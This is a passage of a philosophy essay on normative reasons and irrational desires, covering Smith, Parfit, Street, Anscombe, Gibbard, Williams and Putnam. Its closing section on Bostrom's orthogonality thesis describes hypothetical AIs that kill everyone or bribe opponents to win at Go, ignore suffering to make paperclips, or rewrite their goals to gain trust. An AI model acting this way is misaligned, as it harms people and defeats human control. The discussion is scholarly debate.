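On Brandt's and Railton's accounts, informed desires may differ from person to person. The philosopher Michael Smith wanted a test that would give everyone the same result. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argued that you have normative reason to do what you would want yourself to do in your actual circumstances if you were fully rational. A fully rational person has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made her desires as coherent and unified as she can. Smith claimed that if there are any normative reasons, all fully rational people would converge on the same desires about what to do in any given situation.

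As evidence, Smith pointed out that people have come to agree on moral questions that once divided them, such as whether slavery is acceptable. But this agreement may have other causes. Many defenders of slavery had false beliefs about the people they enslaved, and many of their critics appealed to a concern for suffering that both sides already had. It doesn't follow that people who shared no concerns would come to agree.

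Imagine two people deciding whether to drain a marsh. One cares most about leaving nature wild, and the other cares most about giving people comfortable homes. Both know exactly which birds will die and how many families will have somewhere to live. Each can make their desires more coherent by giving up those that don't fit with the rest, but this may make the two disagree more.

Smith could say that at least one of them can't be fully rational, but he would have to explain why. If being fully rational includes caring about the right things, we need to know what those are before we can use his test. If it requires only true beliefs and coherent desires, someone like Talia might pass the test and still want to count blades of grass. Alternatively, rational people might converge because they would all recognise reasons that exist anyway. Their agreement would then be evidence of what those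 reasons are, but it wouldn't make them reasons.

Smith believed that fully rational people would converge, but he accepted that if they could disagree forever about the marsh, his view would imply that there was no normative reason either to drain it or to leave it alone.

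## Goals that seem irrational whatever else is wanted

If a man's preferences are consistent and he knows all the relevant facts, neither decision theory nor a test of full information gives grounds to criticise what he wants. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) described such a man whom he still considered irrational.

### Future Tuesday Indifference

The man cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it, except that he never cares about pains or pleasures on a future Tuesday. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him. So he would choose a painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one next Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is only a calendar convention.

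People sometimes have reasons to choose the worse of two pains. They may want to do penance, for example, or to make themselves tougher. But this man prefers agony on Tuesday only because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit thought that this was no reason at all. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The man has no false beliefs, and at any one time his preferences fit together.
2. If reasons depended only on what consistent and informed people want at the time, he would have no reason on Monday to choose the Wednesday operation.
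3. He does have a reason to choose it, because it will hurt much less.
4. So some reasons don't depend on what people want at the time.

Parfit also called the man irrational, meaning that the man's pattern of concern is open to rational criticism. This goes further than the argument, because people can have a reason without being irrational for ignoring it. Someone who mistakes petrol for gin and tonic, for example, has a reason not to drink it but isn't irrational if he does. But Parfit's man knows how much each operation will hurt, so ignorance doesn't excuse him.

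Nobody has this attitude, so Parfit compared it with more familiar ones. Many people, for example, put off an ordeal even though waiting will make it worse. In 1984 he allowed that it was perhaps defensible to care less about a pain because it is further away. But in a later interview in the journal *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) claimed that distance in time was no reason to postpone an ordeal.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit was more critical of a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away. This man would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. Parfit also described a man who gives generously to flood victims living within a mile of him but cares little about those living slightly further away. Parfit thought this second man was irrational, but that someone who cared about nobody but himself might be merely deplorable.

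The more generous man is the more irrational one, though this may seem strange, because he treats other people's suffering as a reason to help and then ignores the same suffering a few streets away. But he may sincerely care about the one-mile line, as Felix cared about the length of a painting's title. In that case, a Humean cannot criticize his concerns as inconsistent.

Parfit (2017) even claimed Hume as an ally in *Responses*, quoting his remark that nothing in human nature causes "more fatal errors in our conduct" than preferring nearer goods to greater ones. Parfit concluded that Hume really thought such preferences were contrary to reason, whatever Hume wrote elsewhere. But Hume could have thought them disastrous without thinking that they conflict with reason.

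### Street's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what follows from that person's values together with the facts. This view, called Humean constructivism, implies that a fully coherent man who didn't care about future Tuesdays could have no reason to choose the Wednesday operation. Street's paper "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009) argues that he seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell discussed her argument in a blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

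Street points out that if the man's attitude changes at midnight, he works against himself. On Monday he arranges to suffer the next day, and on Tuesday he tries to get out of it. He might pay £1 on Monday to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and then another £1 on Tuesday morning to move it back. Chappell adds that it's almost as if a new person takes over the man's body every Tuesday, so we may be reacting partly to the man forcing suffering on someone who doesn't want it.

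Street therefore imagined Indy, whose attitude never changes. He doesn't care about pain on Tuesdays, even while he is feeling it. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, he becomes detached from his pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to have his operation on a Tuesday.

Chappell objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If Indy were in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and work out that it was Tuesday. He may simply prefer to have pain on the days when it bothers him least.

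Chappell separates the two preferences by offering Indy a choice. On Tuesday, we can convince him that it is Wednesday and use a machine to give him the full experience of intense suffering. Or we can wait until Wednesday and give him moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

Chappell is right that Indy, as Street describes him, isn't the man we wanted to know about. Street could answer that we find the choice of intense suffering irrational only because we hate suffering ourselves and can't set this aside when we imagine Indy. Our hatred of suffering may explain the judgement, but it doesn't show that the judgement is wrong.

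### Disliking a pain and wanting to avoid it

Parfit's Agony Argument, in *On What Matters* (2011), is more general. Sobel (2011) explains in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* that it targets subjectivism, the view that all of a person's reasons come from that person's desires or similar attitudes. Parfit claimed that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, but that someone might have no desire now to avoid it, even after thinking carefully about the facts. He concluded that subjectivists can't account for this reason, so their view must be false.

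Parfit distinguished disliking a sensation from wanting not to be in that state. We can dislike a sensation only while we are having it, but we can want now to avoid one next week. He thought we have no reasons to like or dislike particular sensations. Some people love cold showers and others hate them, and neither group is making a mistake. But if someone does intensely dislike a sensation, being in that state is bad, which gives the person a reason to want to avoid it.

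This distinction helps with Indy's case. If he doesn't dislike what he feels on Tuesdays, Parfit can agree that nothing bad is happening to him and that he may as well have the operation then. If he intensely dislikes it but doesn't care that he is in this state, Parfit would say he has a strong reason to care. Street would have to say he may have no such reason, which is much harder to believe.

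Sobel thinks subjectivists have a better reply. He argues that likings may be a particularly well-informed kind of desire, because someone who is tasting a whisky knows exactly what it tastes like. He also thinks Parfit understood subjectivism too narrowly. If subjectivists can count attitudes people will have later, they can agree with Parfit about his original example. The man will intensely dislike the pain when Tuesday comes, and this gives him a reason on Monday to avoid it.

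A subjectivist who says this has given up instrumentalism, because the reason doesn't serve any goal the man has on Monday, but the reason still depends on one of his attitudes. So the Tuesday example is good evidence against the view that only *present* desires give people reasons, but it doesn't show that any reason is independent of everything the person will ever like or want.

Michael Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, argues that coherence alone might require people to want to avoid agony. He thinks a rational person has the capacities to believe what the evidence supports and to get what they want. These can conflict, as when a father who badly wants to believe his son is innocent manages it by ignoring the evidence. Smith argues that, to be fully coherent, people must want not to interfere with their own or anyone else's use of these capacities, now or in the future. Agony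 stops people from thinking and acting, so fully rational people would want to avoid it.

Parfit objected that subjectivists can't say this, because they can require people to deliberate carefully but not to reach any particular conclusion about what to care about. Smith replies that even if subjectivists don't start by assuming a requirement to care about something, one may follow from a requirement to be coherent.

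That is possible, but Smith's argument makes the reason to avoid agony strangely indirect. Severe pain seems bad because of how it feels, even if the person in pain can still think clearly. It is also hard to see why coherence should make anyone care about *other* people's capacities. A torturer could have perfectly coherent beliefs and desires while making it impossible for his victims to think.

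### Radios and saucers of mud

Most people would understand the man who doesn't care about Tuesdays when he says he wants to avoid pain on Wednesday. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a want that is harder to understand. Someone says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it. Anscombe thought they would then try to find out what he saw in the mud, such as whether it was a symbol of something or he found it delightful. If he says no to every such suggestion, it becomes unclear what he means by saying he wants it.

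Warren Quinn raises the same difficulty in "Putting Rationality in Its Place" (1993). He imagines a man who turns on radios, but not because he wants to hear music or the news, or even to get rid of the silence. Quinn concluded that a desire can help make an action reasonable only if the person sees something good in what they desire.

The two men may seem to have irrational goals. Parfit held that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. But if wanting a thing requires seeing some good in it, as Anscombe thought, then these men don't really have goals, so they don't have irrational ones. Turning on radios would be more like a tic or a hiccup, which people don't consider irrational.

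Which description is better depends on what the man does. If his hand moves to the switch whenever he passes a radio, that seems like a tic. But suppose he hears of a silent radio in his neighbour's attic, borrows a ladder, and cancels his dinner plans to reach it. We could then criticise him if he forgot the ladder, as we could criticise Talia for losing count of her blades of grass. It seems clear what he is trying to do, but not why he would want to do it. If that is enough for him to have a goal, we can still ask whether the goal is irrational.

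Anscombe could insist that even this man must see some good in what he is doing, or we wouldn't understand him as acting on purpose. But people sometimes feel drawn to things they see nothing good in. Parfit mentions people who feel an urge to jump at the edge of a precipice, although they want neither to die nor to soar through the air. These people don't usually try to jump, though, so Anscombe could say that they don't want to jump, in her sense of "want".

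Even if Anscombe is right, a goal can meet her requirement very easily. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested that someone might want there to be parsley on the moon just because he liked the idea. Parfit called this "an excellent whim". The man with the saucer might likewise enjoy owning something that nobody else would want. So the requirement rules out a few very strange wants, but not most bad ones. It also doesn't rule out indifference to pain on future Tuesdays, because the man has an ordinary reason to avoid pain on Wednesday. He lacks concern about pain on Tuesday, and we can't learn which things people must want from a theory of what wanting is.

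### A man who enjoys counting grass

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, though he is clever enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls thought we would naturally look for another explanation, such as that the man counts grass to avoid other people. But he defined a person's good by the plan of life that person would choose after careful and informed deliberation. If this man would choose to count grass, Rawls accepted that doing so was good for him.

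Rawls's man enjoys counting, so he has an obvious reason to carry on, unlike the man with the radios or Talia, who gets no great pleasure from her counting. Parfit thought that wanting to eat something because you like the taste can't be irrational, even if the food disgusts everyone else. Pleasure in counting is less purely physical than pleasure in a taste, but it seems to support the man's goal in a similar way.

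People who think achievement matters apart from enjoyment may still say that a man who enjoys only counting grass is wasting his life. If a treatment would let him enjoy mathematics as much as he now enjoys counting, they would say he has a reason to take it. An instrumentalist would say he has a reason only if the treatment would serve something he already wants. But neither has to call him irrational for counting grass today, since he doesn't enjoy anything else.

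### The starving woman and the emperor

Allan Gibbard gave much more serious examples in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). He imagined an "ideally coherent anorexic", a woman who would rather starve to death than have a body plump enough to keep her alive. She knows that she will die, and nothing else she wants conflicts with her choice. Unlike her, many people with anorexia also want to get better. Gibbard also imagined an ideally coherent version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula, who wants other people to suffer as much as possible and has no false beliefs or conflicting desires that we could use to change his mind.

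When we condemn such goals, we may mean that the goal is bad, that the person has a reason to drop it, or that the person is irrational to have it. One of these can be true when the others are false. For example, suppose a woman training for a marathon has a heart defect that no doctor has noticed. She has a strong reason to give up her goal, but the goal isn't bad and she isn't irrational to have it.

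Philosophers can also give different verdicts on Caligula, depending on what they think about values, reasons and rationality:

| Position | His goal is bad | He has a reason to drop it | He is irrational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumentalism | Yes, at least by our values | No | No |
| Humean constructivism | Yes, by our values | No | No |
| Realism about value, with desire-based reasons | Yes, as a matter of fact | No | No |
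| Realism about value-based reasons, with rationality as coherence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Realism about value-based reasons, with substantive rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kantian constructivism | Yes | Yes | Yes, if agency requires moral principles |
| Expressivism | Yes | Yes, if the speaker accepts norms that count against it | Yes, if the speaker's norms of rationality forbid it |
| Error theory about all values and reasons | No | No | No |

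As with the madman who wants a nuclear war, we can't show that Caligula is irrational just by rejecting the fact/value dichotomy.

Street accepts that a coherent Caligula would have no reason to stop being cruel. But she thinks almost any real tyrant has other values that count against his cruelty, so a coherent Caligula would be more like an alien than like anyone we know. The rest of us would still have strong reasons to stop him. These points make her view easier to accept, but his victims would suffer just as much if he were an alien, and realists think their suffering gives him a reason to stop.

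Parfit could go further and call Caligula irrational. Parfit was unsure whether it is irrational to have no concern for other people, but Caligula also actively wants something worth avoiding. Realists who use "irrational" only for incoherence wouldn't call Caligula irrational, though they would agree that he ignores very strong reasons.

In Gibbard's 1990 theory, to call something rational is to express your acceptance of norms that permit it. Someone who accepts norms that forbid starving oneself to be thin can therefore call a woman who does so irrational, even if she breaks no norm she accepts. An expressivist who cares only about coherence would disagree, and expressivism doesn't settle which view is right.

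Parfit once thought that noncognitivism must be fundamentally mistaken, or nothing would matter. But according to a review of his last book, *On What Matters, Volume III*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he later tried to interpret rival theorists as trying to grasp the same normative reality as he was.

Caligula is a better case than the man with the operation for testing whether reasons can be completely independent of what people want. The man will dislike the pain on Tuesday, so a subjectivist can find a reason in his later attitudes. Caligula never comes to dislike what he does, and only his victims feel the pain. But philosophers also disagree more about Caligula. Sobel notes that many subjectivists accept that whether people have reasons to be moral depends on what they care about, but that it would be much harder to say the same of reasons to avoid one's own agony.

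## Whether a criticism must be able to move the person criticised

In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that people's reasons depend on what they already care about. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation, starting from their existing motives, could motivate them to do it. If Williams was right, we can still call Caligula cruel, but we can't truthfully tell him he has a reason to stop.

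Williams called a person's existing motives their "subjective motivational set". It includes desires, but also loyalties, projects, emotional habits and dispositions to judge things good or bad. An internal reason depends on something in this set, and an external reason would not.

Williams thought that wanting to do something gives a person no reason to do it if the desire rests on a false belief. In his example, a man who wants gin drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin. The man acts rationally, given what he believes, but on Williams's view he has no reason to drink the petrol. A person can also have a reason without knowing it. If there is real gin in the cupboard behind him, the man may have a reason to open the cupboard.

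Williams thought deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining. Someone with two aims may see how to achieve both by doing one first. Someone who imagines a plan in more detail may lose the desire for it. Williams saw no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration, and he readily accepted that it will therefore often be unclear whether a person has a reason to do something.

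Williams also accepted that a man who needs medicine has no reason to take it if he doesn't care about his health and no deliberation would make him care. He thought that when we insist the man does have a reason, we are usually assuming that at some level he wants to be well.

### Owen Wingrave

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave comes from a long line of soldiers, and his family insists that he join the army. Owen hates everything about military life. His family might say that the family's honour is a reason for him to join, and they wouldn't take this back on learning that none of his motives could lead him there. They would be claiming that he has an external reason. Williams's argument against them goes roughly as follows:

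1. If family honour is a reason for Owen to join, then he must be able to join for that reason.
2. To do so, he would have to come to believe that it is a reason, and so gain a new motive.
3. If the reason was there all along, he must be able to reach this belief by deliberating correctly, and not just because his family's speeches worked on him.
4. He can only deliberate from the motives he has, and none of them leads to joining.
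5. So family honour is not a reason for Owen to join.

Philosophers usually think Williams relies on the Humean view that beliefs can't motivate anyone without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) points out that this reading makes his argument weak, because many of his opponents reject the Humean view. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, claims that everyone has misunderstood the argument. On his reading, Williams thought a reason is an explanation of what a person would be moved to do if they deliberated soundly and without error or ignorance. Family honour can't explain why Owen would join the army unless something in him responds to it.

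Finlay's reading fits the essay better, since Williams allowed that Owen might be moved by *believing* that he had an external reason. But an opponent can reject this definition of a reason. In the encyclopedia's example, Caroline is deciding whether to eat at a restaurant that serves doughnut-sized onion rings. Perhaps the onion rings are a reason because they explain why it would be good for her to go, not because they explain why she would. If so, Williams needs another argument to show that reasons depend on motives.

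### Conversion and upbringing

In *Might there be external reasons?* (1995), John McDowell questioned the third step. He agreed that Owen might be unable to reason his way to a new motive. But he denied that people can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating from what they already care about. They may need something more like a conversion, or they may have needed a better upbringing.

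Suppose Edith grew up in a house where nobody took any notice of the servants. She rings for her maid at all hours and doesn't care that the maid is exhausted. Arguments don't move her, because they can't appeal to anything she already cares about. Then Edith falls seriously ill, the maid nurses her for a month, and the experience changes what she cares about. She now thinks she always had a reason to let the maid sleep, and she may be right, even though no argument brought her to that view.

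The Wingraves could tell a similar story about Owen. Perhaps a few months in a good regiment would convert him, and he would then say that family honour had been a reason all along. McDowell can't distinguish the two conversions by how they happened, so he has to rely on the ethical judgement that a servant's exhaustion matters in a way that a military tradition doesn't. The same problem arises outside ethics. Both propaganda and good teaching can change people's beliefs without argument, and we often have to ask whether the new beliefs are true to decide which has happened. But McDowell's answer assumes that there are ethical truths for Edith to get right.

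McDowell's standard is what an ideally virtuous person would be moved to do, but someone less virtuous may have good reason to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Gary Watson's example of a squash player who is so angry at losing that he might smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. A virtuous player would cross the court and shake hands, but this one has a good reason to stay where he is. We therefore have to ask what a virtuous person would want someone with his temper to do, just as Railton asked what an informed adviser would want for the actual Lonnie.

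T. M. Scanlon gave a different reply in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Williams had allowed that we can sensibly call a person inconsiderate, cruel or selfish. He objected only when the critic insisted on an external reason and so implied that the person was irrational. He called this "bluff". Scanlon answered that when we call someone inconsiderate, we are already saying that they fail to respond to certain reasons, but he didn't think it followed that they were irrational.

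Scanlon and Williams could agree that Caligula is cruel and needn't be irrational, and still disagree about whether he has a reason to stop. Williams could say that in calling him cruel, we only measure him against what matters to *us*. We seem to mean more than that, because we think Caligula is ignoring something about his victims. Williams would reply that people often claim more than they can justify when they criticise others.

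Williams later suggested that blame can create the reason it seems to appeal to. A father may have no interest in visiting his son in hospital, but he wants his friends' respect, and once they blame him for staying away he has a reason to go. This is plausible about many people, but it makes blame look more like a way of managing them than a judgement about what they deserve. Blame also wouldn't create a reason for a Caligula who didn't care what anyone thought of him.

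### Putnam's selfish man

Putnam came to Williams's argument through Theresa, who wanted to find reasons for the life she chose. He thought Owen was a misleading example, because Owen rejects the value his family appeals to. He asked us to consider a person of good will who doesn't want to be selfish but denies that a particular act is selfish.

Suppose Daniel retires to Spain and leaves his sister to look after their mother, who has dementia. He knows that his sister is up most nights and has given up her job, but he thinks he has done his share and is entitled to go. His sister says he is being selfish. Daniel considers this honestly, and nothing he cares about leads him to agree. Putnam would say that if his sister is right, Daniel already has a reason not to go. Daniel cares about not being selfish, but this reason doesn't move him because he doesn't think he is being selfish.

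Williams can treat Daniel like the man with the petrol, so he doesn't have to dismiss the sister's criticism as an appeal to an external reason, though Putnam thought he did. That man's motives don't lead him to discover his mistake either, since the petrol looks like gin and he is looking forward to drinking it. We correct his belief and then ask what his motives would lead him to do. If we correct Daniel's belief too, his wish not to be selfish counts against going to Spain, so he has an internal reason not to go. Putnam's stipulation that Daniel has no internal reason to *accept* that he is being selfish doesn't rule this out, because Williams's theory is about reasons for acting, not believing.

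This reply is easy to accept if "selfish" is a purely factual word. If it just meant "acting without a thought for anyone else", Daniel could be wrong about whether he was selfish just as people can be wrong about what is in a bottle. But Daniel did think about his sister. The disagreement is about whether he gave her interests *enough* weight, which is an evaluation. "Selfish" seems to be a thick concept, and to say that Daniel is mistaken, Williams needs there to be a truth about how much the sister's interests should have counted.

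Williams thought that claims that use thick concepts could be true within a social world. If everyone around Daniel agreed about what brothers owe their sisters, Williams could say Daniel was wrong by their standards. Putnam asked about cases where people disagree. If Williams says there is still a truth about whether Daniel is selfish, he can keep his theory, but Daniel's reasons then depend partly on a truth about value that neither Daniel's motives nor his society has settled. If he says there is no such truth, Daniel hasn't made a mistake, and his sister's criticism isn't true.

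The first answer also gives people many more internal reasons than Williams seems to have intended. Putnam pointed out that people of good will want to do what is right. If mistakes about what is right count as false beliefs, such people have an internal reason to do whatever is right, even when they would never work out what that is. Williams considered a similar proposal, that rational people want to do whatever there is reason to do, and replied that it only postpones the problem, because we still have to say what makes it true that there is a reason. Daniel's sister is in a better position because she can say what is selfish about his leaving without first saying that he has a reason to stay.

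Putnam's example shows that Williams can't both restrict errors to neutral matters of fact and agree with Daniel's sister that Daniel has a reason to stay. It doesn't prove that anyone has an external reason, and it doesn't help with Caligula, who knows he is cruel and doesn't mind.

Putnam was also a little unfair to Williams. He quoted Williams as saying that talk of external reasons is "false or incoherent", but Williams had added that it might be "really something else misleadingly expressed". When Daniel's sister says there is a reason for him to stay, she may mean that things would be much better if he did, and Williams could agree with that.

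### Would a good reasoner give up a bad goal?

A goal can be open to rational criticism even if a good reasoner would not give it up. McDowell can hold that Caligula has an excellent reason to stop that he might never find, even by reasoning perfectly from his own motives. This matters in a dispute about artificial intelligence that the philosopher Nick Bostrom began with "The Superintelligent Will" (2012).

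*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses Bostrom's thesis that, in principle, an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. For example, a machine might be far more intelligent than any human and have no final goal except to make paperclips. Bostrom denied that his thesis depends on Hume's view that reason can't assess final goals, though the two sound alike. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Parfit's man who doesn't care about future Tuesdays could have plenty of this skill even if his indifference is irrational. So Bostrom can allow that the paperclip goal is irrational too.

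Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in 2021 that this isn't the kind of intelligence that people worried about AI usually have in mind. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. A superintelligent machine is supposed to be better than humans in virtually every domain of interest, including thinking about ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine a machine with the goal of winning at Go. People who fear such machines expect it to work out that it could improve its chances by bribing its opponent or killing everyone. Müller and Cannon ask why it wouldn't also work out that killing everyone is wrong, and reconsider its goal.

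Häggström replies that the machine could think about its goal, but it would use that goal to judge the alternatives. If a paperclip maker considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would compare how many paperclips each goal would lead to, and its current goal would nearly always lead to more. It could also agree that killing everyone would cause terrible suffering, yet not care about suffering.

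He allows for exceptions. A more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems, and offer to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The paperclip maker would then change its goal, although nobody had shown it anything wrong with making paperclips. Miller and colleagues describe other machines that rewrite their goals so that people will trust their promises. They conclude that not every environment allows intelligence and goals to be combined freely, but accept that almost any combination is possible in some environment.

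According to Häggström, we could rely on an intelligent machine to correct a bad goal only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and anyone who discovered it would act on it. Müller and Cannon's point about ethical reasoning bears mainly on the second condition. It doesn't establish the third, and the man whose despair stops him from wanting to see his daughter is a reason to doubt it.

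Häggström's defence also has a weakness. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that another goal was worthier, he answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its real goal was never just to make paperclips. This is like the Humean's reply about Ines and her climbing trip. If we always accepted such replies, no change of heart would count as a change of final goal. Häggström admits that his argument is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a fixed final goal. He explains well what such a machine would do, but he doesn't prove that intelligent machines will be like that.

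In August 2026, Heylighen argued in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that intelligence and values can't be separated in evolved animals. A bitter taste, for example, both warns an animal that a berry may be poisonous and makes it want to spit the berry out. He thinks intelligence needs values to pick out what is relevant. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns has 30<sup>60</sup>, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, possible sequences, and the real world has far more possibilities. A machine that assessed everything by its effect on paperclips would never finish deciding what to do. Heylighen adds that language models learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with knowledge, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

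This is a good reason to expect that animals won't have just any goals, but Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, not what evolution tends to produce. A sense of relevance can also serve a single goal. Chess programs beat every human player without checking 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, and they select their moves only to win. A machine that could deal with people would need a much broader sense of what matters to them, but a successful con artist uses that same sense to rob people.

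Heylighen himself says that developers must train language models to refuse when someone asks for help with making a bomb. They wouldn't need to if models always acquired people's values along with their knowledge. Even if he is right that language models usually pick up decent values, they learn those values from what people have written. That doesn't show that a good reasoner who started with a terrible goal would give it up through reasoning.
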